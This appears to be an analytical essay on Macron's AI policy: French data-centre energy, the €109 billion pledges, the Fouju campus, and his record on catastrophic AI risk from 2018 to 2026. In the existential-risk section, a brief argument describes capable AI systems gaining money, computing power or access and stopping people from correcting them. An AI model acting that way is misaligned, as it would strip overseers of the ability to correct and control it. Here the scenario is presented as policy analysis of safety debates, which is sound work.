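Macron's word "ready" was the weakest part of the pitch. A data centre near Paris cannot use power from a reactor on the Loire until someone has built the lines and substations between them. The official dossier was more cautious, stating that the government and the grid operator, RTE, were still "considering" a fast track that would connect the largest projects by 2028 or 2029. A policy paper published the same month by the Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025) estimated that installing a data centre in France took at least five years.

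France exports its surplus electricity. *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026), a note led by Pauline Denis for The Shift Project, a think tank that works on reducing carbon emissions, points out that these exports earn money and cut emissions abroad when they replace fossil fuels. If a data centre near Paris uses power that would otherwise have gone to Italy, and an Italian gas plant runs longer to make up for it, the extra emissions are close to those of a data centre that runs on gas, but they occur in Italy. The power is as clean as Macron claimed only when neighbouring countries don't need it, for instance on a sunny and windy afternoon in May.

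Data-centre projects in France grew from 5 GW at the end of 2024 to 14 GW in November 2025 and nearly 21 GW in October 2026, according to Shift Project figures in Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026). The October 2026 total is twice the average surplus Macron was offering.

Developers won't build all of it, because they apply for a connection before they have decided to invest. *Les data centers, révélateurs des tensions du numérique* (2026), a report by the consultancy Sia Partners, describes this as an artificial "reservation" of the grid. The Shift Project's high estimate for 2035 is therefore only 80 TWh a year, or about 9 GW on average. That is still nearly all of the 2024 surplus, and twice what all French transport would use in 2035 once it is electric.

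France also needs that power for its climate plans, which depend on moving cars, heating and factories from oil and gas to electricity. The Shift Project warns that this could eliminate the surplus by 2035. It considers the risk of conflict between these uses limited until then, unless renewable energy grows more slowly than planned. After that, if current trends continue, only a very large and successful programme of new nuclear or renewable power would maintain a surplus. According to the dossier, production would grow by 2 percent a year. Over ten years that would add nearly 120 TWh, enough for the data centres in the high estimate but leaving little for other uses.

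According to the same note, no French data centre runs directly on gas today, but several in Ireland had signed contracts for gas connections by 2025. If the wait for a connection to the French grid gets too long, operators in France may be tempted to do the same, which would undercut the slogan's contrast between plugging in and drilling.

### What was in the €109 billion

The government published its list of pledges without adding them up. The amounts in the dossier total €108.9 billion if every "up to" pledge is counted at its maximum, which is probably how officials reached their figure.

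| Investor | € billion | What it promised |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, with French partners | 30 to 50 | A 1 GW campus, no end date |
| Brookfield (Canada) | 20 | €15 billion for data centres, the rest for related infrastructure; by 2030 |
| Fluidstack (UK) | 10 | First phase of a 1 GW supercomputer, to start in 2026 |
| Amazon (US) | 6 | Cloud services until 2031, announced in May 2024 |
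| Digital Realty (US) | 6 | €5 billion for sites begun since 2020, and perhaps €1 billion more |
| Apollo (US) | up to 5 | Finance for energy projects |
| Evroc (Sweden) | up to 4 | A data centre at Mougins, expected in 2025 |
| Prologis (US) | 3.5 | 400 MW near Paris, by 2030 |
| Iliad (France) | 3 | Data centres, computing power and research |
| Equinix (US) | 0.6 | Additions to an existing plan |
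| Telehouse (Japan) | 0.4 | Space for 25,000 chips, by 2026 |
| Sesterce (France) | 0.4 | A first data centre in the Drôme |

The total depends most on the Emirati sum, which the Emirates had announced four days before the speech as between €30 billion and €50 billion. At the lower figure, the total falls to €89 billion. Excluding Amazon's plan from the year before and the €5 billion for Digital Realty's existing programme reduces it further, to €78 billion. That is still a very large sum for France, and the dossier lists Mistral AI's data centre near Paris, a project of several billion, without an amount. But Macron's "will be confirmed" was too strong for a list in which Apollo was "prepared to finance" projects and Digital Realty would "potentially invest".

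Macron called the money private, and very little of it would come from the French budget, which is what most listeners would have understood him to mean. But MGX, the fund behind the largest pledge, is backed by the Emirati state, and one of its partners turned out to be Bpifrance, a French public bank. The French state also helps with running costs. According to the dossier, large data centres can get a tax rebate of €10.50 per megawatt-hour if they meet environmental conditions, and steady users can get a discount of €5.70 per megawatt-hour on network fees. A 1 GW campus that qualified for both and ran at full power all year would save about €140 million a year.

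Only €3.4 billion of the investment in the table is listed under French investors alone. Two days after the speech, Lopez-Liguori, a deputy from the far-right National Rally, attacked the reliance on Emirati and Canadian money in parliament (Lopez-Liguori, 2025). The minister replied that the French should not be so hard on themselves, and that the summit would help to build a French and European model.

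### "The same ratio"

Macron compared the total with Stargate on both evenings. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes him as saying, "It's the same ratio," and he told the investors that it was "exactly the same if we compare France to the US, as a market".

The €109 billion was worth $112.5 billion at the time, according to Reuters' *France to invest 109 billion euros in AI, Macron announces* (2025). That was 22.5 percent of Stargate's $500 billion, and France has about a fifth as many people as the United States, so Macron was right by population. The French pledges came to about $1,640 per head, against $1,470 for Stargate. The difference was larger relative to GDP, with the French pledges worth 3.6 percent of a year's GDP and Stargate 1.7 percent. The French economy is about 11 percent of the size of the American one, so $54 billion would have matched Stargate.

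The comparison was flawed because Stargate was a single project, while the €109 billion covered nearly every large plan that officials could find, including one from the previous year. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together intended to spend more than $300 billion in 2025 alone, mostly on data centres and chips. Some of that would go abroad, including a little to France, but if all American and French plans were compared, France would be far behind relative to its population, and probably relative to its GDP. Stargate, too, was only a promise at that stage, and MGX was among the backers of both.

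### The Notre-Dame strategy

Macron admitted to the investors that "we are most of the time too slow". His remedy was the "Notre-Dame de Paris strategy", which he explained as "You decide, you streamline all the procedures, somebody is in charge and you deliver."

Fire destroyed Notre-Dame's roof and spire in April 2019, and Macron promised to rebuild the cathedral within five years. Parliament passed a special law that created a public body for the work and relaxed some planning rules. Jean-Louis Georgelin, a retired general, ran the project until his death in 2023. The cathedral reopened in December 2024, two months before the speech. *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI* (Hallam, 2025) gives the rebuilding time as five years. It took nearly five years and eight months, which is still very fast for a medieval building.

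The dossier describes three measures to speed up the building of data centres. First, officials had identified 35 sites totalling more than 1,200 hectares, with 16 available immediately and 9 more by 2028. Four of the sites belonged to the electricity company EDF and lay next to high-voltage equipment. Second, permits would be faster. A recent law on green industry had cut the best-case time for an authorisation from nine months to six, and a bill then before parliament would let large data centres count as projects of "major national interest", with quicker changes to local planning rules. Third, there would be fewer opportunities to object. The bill would take data centres out of the scope of the national commission that organises public debates, and opponents would lose one level of appeal, which the government expected to save between 9 and 18 months.

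Notre-Dame is an odd model for building data centres. The state owned the cathedral, donors had given more than €800 million within months of the fire, and almost everyone in France wanted it rebuilt. Macron set the deadline for people who worked for him. A data centre belongs to a company that can wait, shrink the project or build in Spain instead, and the neighbours may not want it. Companies were given a task force and an email address to contact, but there was no equivalent of General Georgelin, who led the cathedral's restoration.

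The method works best on what the state controls, such as permits and the grid. Macron also used it on announcements. In April 2026 he challenged Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investor SoftBank, to have a French project ready by 1 June. By the deadline they had announced €75 billion of investment, and that day Macron said, "We did it" (Macron, 2026, *Déclaration du Président de la République en présence de Masayoshi Son*).

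### What had happened by late 2026

By January 2026, almost a year after the speech, the government had identified 63 suitable sites, and developers had secured 26 of them, according to the Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026). Of the 13 developers with announcements from the summit and later investment events, more than three-quarters had a site or were close to having one. Companies were looking for 28.6 GW in all, of which 5.8 GW had both a site and a commitment to connect it. About a month earlier, *La Tribune* had estimated that nearly €90 billion of the €109 billion was secure, as Observatoire des multinationales' *Follow the money* reports.

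"Secure" here means having land and a place in the queue for electricity. Even the five fast-track sites, which had the best connections, would need three to four years to get more than 700 MW. Stargardter reported for Reuters at the time of the summit that Fluidstack's supercomputer was due to start in 2026, but the machine can't have reached its planned gigawatt by then if no site in France could supply that much power. Digital Realty had said its new investment would give it more than 25 French data centres. In 2026 one of its managers told deputies at the Assemblée nationale that it was running 17.

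The Emirati campus is the most advanced of the giant projects. MGX and its partners chose Fouju, a village of about 650 people south-east of Paris, and raised the planned power to 1.4 GW. On 26 January 2026 they signed a fast-track contract with the grid operator, which promised 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029 (RTE, 2026). A public inquiry from 30 April to 30 May covered the environmental permits, a change to the village's planning rules and a building permit for the first three data centres (local authority of Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, *Calendrier du projet Campus IA*, 2026). In June the construction group Eiffage won the contract for the substation (World Construction Network, *Eiffage wins contract Campus AI*). The first phase is due in 2028.

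If the partners keep to that date, they will have gone from announcement to operation in about three years, instead of the usual five or more. This is the best evidence that the Notre-Dame approach can work. But "you can plug, it's ready" was far from true, since the flagship project should have about a sixth of its electricity almost three years after the speech.

The money is also arriving in stages. In June 2026 the partners announced a second site and a goal of 3 GW across the country. The second site "doubles the initial investment", according to Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026), and Euronext's *Factbox major investment pledges Choose France summit* puts the second site at about €7.5 billion. If both are right, the partners had until then committed about €7.5 billion to Fouju, or 15 percent of the €50 billion that counted towards Macron's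 total.

New investment pledges came faster than construction. Choose France, the yearly event at which Macron courts foreign investors, had already produced €40.8 billion of announcements across all industries in May 2025. Amazon, Brookfield and Digital Realty were on both that list and the summit's (France Diplomatie, *8e édition du Sommet Choose France*, 2025), so the two totals can't just be added together. In June 2026 the event drew pledges of more than €110 billion for AI and data centres, including €75 billion from SoftBank for three sites in the north. That was more than the Paris summit had raised, and would add about 10 GW of capacity. But officials and investors warned that the grid and slow permits could delay the projects (Chang, *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, 2026), although Macron had promised to fix both problems sixteen months earlier.

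### "Its current trajectory is unsustainable"

Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, gave one of the first warnings about AI's energy use when she opened the event on 10 February, hours before he told investors to "plug, baby, plug". "We know that AI can help mitigate climate change," she said, "but we also know that its current trajectory is unsustainable" (Milmo, 2025, *'Engine of inequality'*, *Guardian*).

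The two speeches conflict less than they seem to, because Bouverot was talking about how much energy AI uses worldwide and Macron about how much carbon each unit of that energy emits in France. A country with very clean data centres can still add to the total. Macron connects the two in his preface to the dossier, where he claims that France will reduce the industry's global footprint if it hosts major infrastructure. This is true only when a data centre in France replaces one in a country that burns more coal and gas, and in a boom many French data centres will be built in addition to those elsewhere.

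Supporters of the policy have since given a better reply. More than half of the electricity behind French people's own use of digital services is consumed abroad, mostly on dirtier grids, according to the Groupe de travail numérique (2026), a working group that the government set up. Bringing that computing to France would cut emissions without requiring anyone to use more of it. But new data centres are not required to serve French users. The Shift Project puts the share of French use that depends on foreign data centres at 60 percent, but it denies that hosting more data centres guarantees greater digital sovereignty. French companies account for only 9 percent of the capacity that developers have reserved in France, according to a Breizh-Info headline. *Behind the data center boom in France* (2026), by the Observatoire des multinationales, a group that investigates large companies, argues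 that the American technology giants and the financial sector stand to gain most.

Lindgaard (2025), in *Électricité partout, sobriété nulle part*, an article for the news site Mediapart, objects to the slogan. She writes that Europeans had mocked Trump for wanting to drill without limit, and asks why it was more reasonable to invite industry to plug in without limit. The two slogans are hardly equal, since nuclear power is much better for the climate than oil. But she is right that Macron offered no principle for deciding when to say no. He offered industry 90 TWh of electricity without mentioning that steelworks and heat pumps might need it.

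Grid capacity is already tight in some places. Piquard reported that Marseille had considered a moratorium on new data centres before the summit. The Paris region holds 151 of the country's roughly 300 data centres and 64 percent of their electrical capacity, and its planning agency warned in November 2026 that this capacity could grow almost sixfold by 2035, according to Le Fil IA's *L'Institut Paris Région prévient que la puissance des data centers franciliens pourrait* (2026).

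Jobs are also a contentious issue. According to a count by the research firm Trendeo, cited in *Data centers* (Montor, 2026), investors put €67 billion into French data-centre projects in 2025 for only 2,800 jobs, or about €24 million per job. The industry promises 50,000 direct jobs by 2030. A data centre, like a motorway, may still be worth having even if it employs few people.

### Fouju

An Agence France-Presse reporter visited the village in June 2026 for *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, published by Terra Daily. The regional environmental authority had called the campus "extraordinary" in scale, with 11 buildings 20 metres high and consumption of about 850 MW. The story equates this with 200,000 French homes, which is right only if each home uses more than four kilowatts at once, as on a very cold evening. At average household consumption over a year, 850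 MW would supply about 1.5 million homes.

Jean-François Dupont, who heads the local branch of the environmental federation FNE, accepts that France needs data centres, "but not monsters like this one". He worries about exhaust from the 613 backup generators, which need regular testing, about "forever chemicals" from the 680 cooling systems, and about extra heat in summer. Because of the generators, the site would not be entirely clean even with a clean grid. Other residents moved to Fouju for the quiet and fear years of construction.

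The mayor, Jonathan Wochenmayer, expects millions of euros a year in tax for a village whose annual budget is €650,000. He has thought of spending it on new pavements, school repairs and help for people at home. The site is 2.8 kilometres from the village, and he thinks the other projects proposed for the land would have brought more traffic. He concedes there is no plan to reuse all the waste heat. The backers promise 300 to 500 jobs.

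"If the data centre weren't here, it would have been somewhere else," he said. This is Macron's climate argument applied to a village, and it leaves out the same possibility, that a campus this large might not have been built at all. About a hundred people held a protest picnic at the end of May. By October the project faced six legal appeals, all brought by environmental groups, according to Blot's *Réduire l'empreinte environnementale et climatique d'un méga centre de données*.

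## Catastrophic and existential risk: what he said and what he left out

In a speech on 10 February 2025, Macron told investors that they could plug in their data centres at once. He did not use the words "risk", "danger" or "threat" anywhere in the speech, and his closing words included "Vive l'intelligence artificielle !" Fifteen months earlier, his government had signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm.

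### The record from 2018 to the Paris summit

Macron said almost nothing in his speeches from 2018 to 2025 about superintelligence, extinction, loss of control, the singularity or AI-made pandemics. The table classifies his main statements as affirmations if he calls such a risk real, denials if he calls it unreal, and passing mentions if he refers to a large or unspecified danger without elaborating.

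| Statement | The closest he came | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Collège de France, March 2018 | A world expert body to "measure" scientific developments | Silence, in published accounts |
| *Wired*, March 2018 | Opposition to AI that kills; a threat to "national cohesion" | Passing mention |
| UNESCO, November 2018 | Cyberattacks on hospitals, with no link to AI | Silence |
| Global Partnership on AI, December 2020 | Technology that could "threaten the universal values" of the UN | Silence |
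| VivaTech, June 2023 | Nothing | Silence, in published quotations |
| CNBC, May 2024 | "So we have risks. We have to assess them" | Passing mention |
| Paris summit, 10 February 2025 | AI tools as "assistants" | Silence |
| Paris summit, 11 February 2025 | Rules against AI for "mass control or destruction" | Passing mention |

In the statements listed in the table, Macron neither affirmed nor denied that AI could wipe out humanity.

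Two remarks Macron made in May 2024 could be mistaken for comments on existential risk if read out of context. He called AI "an existential battle", but he was talking about Europe's ability to create wealth. On CNBC he rejected AI as "a substitute of humanity", but he had just been talking about factory robots and went straight on to good and bad jobs. The second AI summit had ended in Seoul the day before the interview. In CNBC's excerpts he mentions only the next one, in Paris, and the only topic he names for it is intellectual property.

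At UNESCO in 2018, Macron came close to describing a catastrophe when he spoke of cyberattacks that could disrupt nearly every hospital in the countries represented there. He didn't connect them with AI, which was much worse at hacking then than it is now. In 2020 he told the Global Partnership on AI that harms such as surveillance and disinformation were "already" obstructing progress. Because he was listing existing harms, he left out any that hadn't happened yet.

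In these years, Macron came closest to raising catastrophic risk in his closing address in Paris. Anadolu Agency reported that he asked for a framework to stop people from using AI for "mass control or destruction", so he had misuse in mind, though he didn't describe a weapon or an attack.

His word "assistants", from the evening before, touches on the other main fear, that systems might escape control. In French, he promised that AI tools would be assistants that let people go faster, not something that made them give up the world they believe in. Researchers who fear a loss of control doubt that AI will remain an assistant. Their argument runs roughly like this:

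1. Companies train AI systems to pursue goals over many steps with less and less supervision.
2. Nobody can yet check reliably which goals a system has learned.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and gains money, computing power or access, so a capable system may have a reason to stop people from correcting it.
4. If it also plans and writes code better than the people in charge of it, they may fail to stop it.

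Yann LeCun, whom Macron has consulted and praised, rejects the third step. He thinks that people who expect machines to seek power are projecting human nature onto them, and that engineers will make AI safe as they made jet engines safe, by building it and improving it. His opponents reply that the argument requires only that a machine have a goal and plan competently, not that it desire power. They add that aviation engineers could learn from crashes because each one killed only a tiny share of humanity. Macron did not address this debate in any of the statements in the table.

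How much can be inferred from his silence depends on where and when he was speaking. Even a president deeply worried about engineered viruses would have little reason to mention them to people about to finance data centres. In 2018, when language models could barely write a coherent page, hardly any head of government talked about losing control of AI. More can be inferred from the address of 11 February 2025, because he was speaking to other leaders at his own summit, after two earlier summits had dealt with exactly these dangers. He said only a few words about mass destruction, which was very little for that occasion.

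### The *Fortune* headline

*Fortune* supplied the denial that Macron's speeches lack. Its headline of June 2023 began by stating that he "isn't worried about A.I. destroying humanity".

The article is a morning newsletter for executives. Peter Vanham had attended VivaTech the day before, and much of his report is about nuclear fusion and hydrogen. Vanham and Gordon note that AI leaders in the United States were warning Washington to regulate the technology before it could "destroy humanity", whereas Macron was urging French start-ups to catch up "rather than threatening to regulate or tax them". They quote him only on investment, and nothing in the article suggests that anyone asked him about extinction.

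The headline therefore rests on the inference that Macron can't be worried about AI because he wants to invest heavily in it, but people can do both. Two weeks earlier, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies were investing far more than France. The contrast with Washington is also overstated, because Macron complained at the same event that Europe was regulating too slowly.

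The headline may still be true, but it was a guess. It was LeCun who dismissed the danger in Paris that week, calling such fears "preposterously ridiculous" at an event held by his employer, Meta.

### Bletchley

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and called it the AI Safety Summit. It was about "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Macron was visiting Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, and his finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, represented France.

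France signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories accepted that frontier models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern, along with problems in keeping AI systems under control and in line with human intent. This is the clearest French commitment on the subject before 2026, though it came from Macron's government rather than from Macron himself.

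Two weeks later, Macron publicly backed his government's resistance to binding European rules for foundation model developers. CFG criticised that position soon after Bletchley. It thought such models were nearing the point where they could pose a serious risk of misuse and "perhaps even loss of control".

France's two positions did not strictly contradict each other. The declaration had no legal force, and its signatories could agree that a danger existed while disagreeing about who should make rules against it. But they had also agreed that developers of unusually powerful models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. Just after signing, France was asking Europe to leave this testing to codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties.

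At Bletchley the British also announced that South Korea would co-host a smaller, mostly virtual meeting within six months, and that France would host the next full summit in a year. The French summit took place fifteen months after Bletchley. Macron had been offering to bring the world together on AI since 2018, so the role suited him. It also gave his government, which was among those that liked the British agenda least, control of the next summit's agenda.

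### From "Safety" to "Action"

The South Korean organisers had already dropped the word "safety" from the name of the Seoul summit in May 2024 and made innovation and inclusion core themes, as Pouget notes. France then called its own meeting the AI Action Summit.

The new programme was much broader. France Diplomatie lists three aims: giving many users access to independent, safe and reliable AI, making AI greener, and making its global governance effective and inclusive. The five themes were AI for public services, work, innovation and culture, trust, and governance. The ministry describes the challenges as the reliability of information, basic rights and access. Security fell under the "trust" theme, led by Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the French cybersecurity agency. Milmo reports that the environment and inequality featured in the first exchanges when the summit opened.

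There was a good case for broadening the agenda. Many governments worry most about missing out on AI, and a summit about dangers that only a few American companies could create gave them little to do. Vice-President Kamala Harris had made a similar point in a speech in London during the Bletchley summit, when she asked whether it was not "existential" for an old man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

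Governments already had other places to discuss jobs, copyright and energy, but the summits were the only regular occasion when ministers met the heads of the leading laboratories to talk about catastrophic harm. Extra topics took time away from that discussion, and no other meeting made up for the lost time.

Paris did produce something on extreme risk. At Seoul, 16 companies had promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks by the Paris summit, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before it or during it. Macron didn't mention this to the investors. Mistral AI had made the same promise but had not published a plan when the summit opened. When Macron praised the company that evening, he didn't mention this.

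The scientific part of the work begun at Bletchley was also ready. Yoshua Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts prepared for the summit and released on 29 January 2025. They sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. They reported that some specialists found loss of control implausible and others likely, but that most agreed existing systems were not yet capable of causing it. This work was very close to what Macron wanted in 2018, when he called for a body that could "measure and organise the collective and democratic debate" on scientific developments, in the words that Cassard quotes. But the leaders did not mention the report in the Paris declaration.

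France also created INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, ten days before the summit. It brings together existing teams: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the research institute INRIA, the national testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a group of state experts on digital platforms. The defence and security secretariat, which reports to the prime minister, runs INESIA with the economy ministry. Its jobs are to analyse systemic risks to national security, support regulation and evaluate how well models work.

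INESIA was a modest start. The British had given their equivalent £100 million at the outset and hired researchers from the leading companies, while the French government did not make INESIA a separate legal entity. Still, the creation of a network led by state security officials to examine dangerous models suggests that Macron did not consider such models a fantasy.

The institute's name also shows why it is risky to read too much into vocabulary. The French *sécurité* can mean both safety and security, so an English reader who counts mentions of "safety" in translated speeches may miss some. France was not the only country to avoid the English word. Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security, and three days later renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

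### "A missed opportunity"

Several well-known researchers left the summit angry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thanked the French government for convening it but called it a "missed opportunity" in a statement on 11 February. He expected AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He thought leaders had to move much faster to keep democracies ahead, address the security risks of powerful models, and deal with the economic upheaval. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety plans rather than rely on the companies' promises.

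Bengio also thought the leaders had missed their chance. In his view, the science showed major risks, and the leaders were not taking the timescale seriously enough. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, complained that the organisers seemed to want to undo Bletchley. Stuart Russell, who had debated neural networks at Macron's event in 2018, thought it negligent not to build on the first two summits. The association he leads had held a conference on AI safety in Paris a few days earlier.

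The organisers mainly replied that trust was one of five themes, and that the earlier summits had neglected the other four. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, disagreed with the critics more fundamentally. She had co-chaired the AI commission that reported to Macron in March 2024. According to Pouget, its members called existential risks hypothetical and argued that they should not drive policy. Macron gave his own reply on 11 February, when he said that AI needed rules to advance.

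The critics had the stronger argument about results. The Paris declaration added nothing of substance on catastrophic harm. A summit on five themes should have had room for one new commitment on the gravest risk, even if that risk is unlikely.

The organisers had reason to question Amodei's motives. Anthropic sells some of the most capable models in the world, and rules that only rich companies can afford would hurt its smaller rivals, including Mistral AI. His proposals therefore deserve close examination, although disclosure would cost a small company little. The objection does not apply to Bengio or Russell, who are academics.

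### 2026: "to lose control"

Macron's emphasis had not changed when he spoke in New Delhi a year later. Digital Watch summarises his whole address under headings such as sovereignty, infrastructure, talent, children and sustainability, and none of the headings concerns extreme risk.

In June 2026, during France's presidency of the G7, Macron called at Évian for rules to keep advanced AI systems out of dangerous hands. He thereby plainly acknowledged the risk of catastrophic misuse, which he had only touched on before.

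He went further on 25 September, in a speech at the Élysée before Pope Leo XIV. Macron said leaders had a responsibility not to let the best models end up "in a few hands" that would decide for all humanity. He added that they must not let the fastest advances "lead us to lose control", according to Agence France-Presse. He also said AI must be "a servant and not a master".

"Lose control" is more naturally read as AI itself slipping out of human control than as voters and governments losing their say over the technology. Macron had already covered the latter danger in the first half of the sentence, with the "few hands", and he presented the loss of control as a separate one. On that reading he affirmed the risk, but he didn't explain how it might happen or mention extinction. Most of the speech's practical content addressed the other danger, since he wanted an "international organisation"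 to keep the best models from being concentrated in a few hands.

Two days before Macron spoke, the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI, where Altman said that the pace of progress required "extreme attention". Puel (2026), in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle*, presents the French foreign minister's account of what he calls an unprecedented episode at the Council.

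The reactions in France show that the subject had become part of ordinary politics. The left-wing presidential candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon, who rarely praises Macron, said that he had "made the right choice" and that the pope, China and more than 20 countries also wanted a world authority. Olivier Faure, the Socialist leader, proposed a yearly meeting of leaders and experts like those on climate change, much like Macron's 2018 suggestion. Faure also wanted a public authority to test AI systems before they go on sale, as the medicines agency does with drugs. France had resisted a similar idea in 2023.

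On 9 November Macron brought about 50 people together in Paris and online, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of major AI laboratories. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* quotes his post on X about the speed of AI's progress: "As we have already seen, this poses real risks to our collective security." He said the participants had committed to better independent and public assessments of the most advanced models, and had agreed on the need to share alerts faster after serious incidents and to hold developers accountable.

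They issued the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The participants call for "tangible and immediate results" in reporting incidents, managing risks and verification. Their first commitment is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and testing methods. The word "safety" was back in the English title, and the Bletchley term "frontier models" was back in the text. The emphasis had also moved towards the technology itself, which evaluations of frontier models test before anyone has chosen a use for it. In November 2023, Macron had asked Europe to regulate the uses of AI and not the technology.

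The participants didn't say what would happen to a developer that fails an evaluation, and a call of this kind isn't binding. Macron had used the same method once before, in November 2018, when he launched a Paris Call on security in cyberspace. More than 370 states, companies and other organisations had joined by the time he spoke at UNESCO, but he said then that "the real challenge will be implementing it."

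It isn't clear what he meant by "as we have already seen". On the day of the meeting, France accused Iran of hacking the refrigeration systems of about 700 shops in October, which spoiled food and started fires. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called it the first large-scale act of cyber sabotage on French soil. The attack makes one on hospitals or the power grid easier to imagine, but Open Magazine treats it as a separate matter and does not report that the hackers used AI, so it is not evidence of a risk from AI.

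Macron still held his older concerns. The next day's Euronews story, *Macron wants AI banned wherever it threatens children* (2026), suggests he was ready to demand such a ban. If the headline is accurate, this is a stronger measure than any he had proposed against a loss of control over AI.

### Why he said so little

Macron may have thought extreme risks improbable before 2026. The advice he received supports this. Cédric Villani called the singularity a myth in 2018, and the members of the 2024 commission largely dismissed the dangers of the most powerful models as hype. They included LeCun, as well as Arthur Mensch and Cédric O of Mistral AI. Macron still called LeCun "our dear Yann" in New Delhi, when he praised LeCun's new research company. Macron's own instincts were similar in 2018, when he told *Wired*, according to Axios, that cars driving without anyone at the wheel were "pure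 imagination". Companies now run driverless taxis in American and Chinese cities.

This evidence is mostly about the people around Macron. Nobody has shown that LeCun changed Macron's mind, and Macron also heard from people who disagreed with LeCun. He invited Russell in 2018, and Bengio's report was ready for his summit. The commission's word "hypothetical" also doesn't mean improbable, and governments do prepare for hypothetical events, as France does by keeping a nuclear arsenal to prevent a nuclear war between great powers.

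Low probability would also be a poor reason for silence. If there were a one in a hundred chance of an AI-assisted attack that killed a million people, the expected number of deaths would be 10,000, about three times the number of people who die on French roads each year. To set such a risk aside, a government has to argue that the chance is much smaller or that nothing useful can be done, and Macron made neither argument.

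He may instead have taken the risk seriously but cared more about present harms and dependence on foreign technology. This fits his speeches better than disbelief does. He returned repeatedly to democracy, bias, disinformation, children and Europe's lag, and the commission recommended roughly that order of priorities. It also explains why his government signed the Bletchley Declaration and created INESIA though he made no speeches about either.

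However, even a low-priority danger should appear somewhere on a long list, and in 2020 this one didn't. Priorities can't explain the quarrel over foundation models either. If models are tested for their ability to help hackers, hospitals are safer now and something far worse is less likely later, so a president worried mainly about present harms had good reason to want those tests.

The least flattering explanation is that Macron avoided the subject because it helped his competitors. From 2023 to early 2025, the warnings came largely from London, Washington and the American laboratories, and they strengthened the case for strict rules on the kind of model Mistral AI was trying to build. The members of his commission openly suspected that talk of extreme risk served to keep newcomers out. Pouget thinks France's alternative was at least partly designed to oppose the American and British focus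 on security. He advised the French to convince others that they were not just protecting their own champions.

No document or remark by Macron shows that he kept quiet for this reason, and it can't explain the years before 2023, since he said just as little in 2018, when Mistral AI did not exist. But the explanation fits the events of 2026 well. By then the American government opposed global governance of AI and had briefly cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. Warnings about powerful AI no longer favoured the United States and instead supported the case for an international body that would give France a say over models it doesn't own. Macron then began to give such warnings.

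A more generous account is that the evidence changed Macron's mind. The models had improved enormously, the head of OpenAI was asking the Security Council for extreme attention, and a reasonable person who had doubted the danger in 2023 might well have reconsidered. The two accounts differ over what Macron would accept for Mistral AI. If the evidence persuaded him, he should want independent tests of French frontier models as much as American ones, even when the tests delay a release, but if he mainly wanted influence, he will want only other countries' models tested.

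Disbelief and other priorities are enough to explain why Macron said little about catastrophic risk from 2018 to 2020, when few leaders thought about it at all. But by the Paris summit in February 2025, he had a signed declaration, a scientific report and a national institute to draw on, and the simplest explanation for how little he said there is that he was trying to attract investment in French AI.
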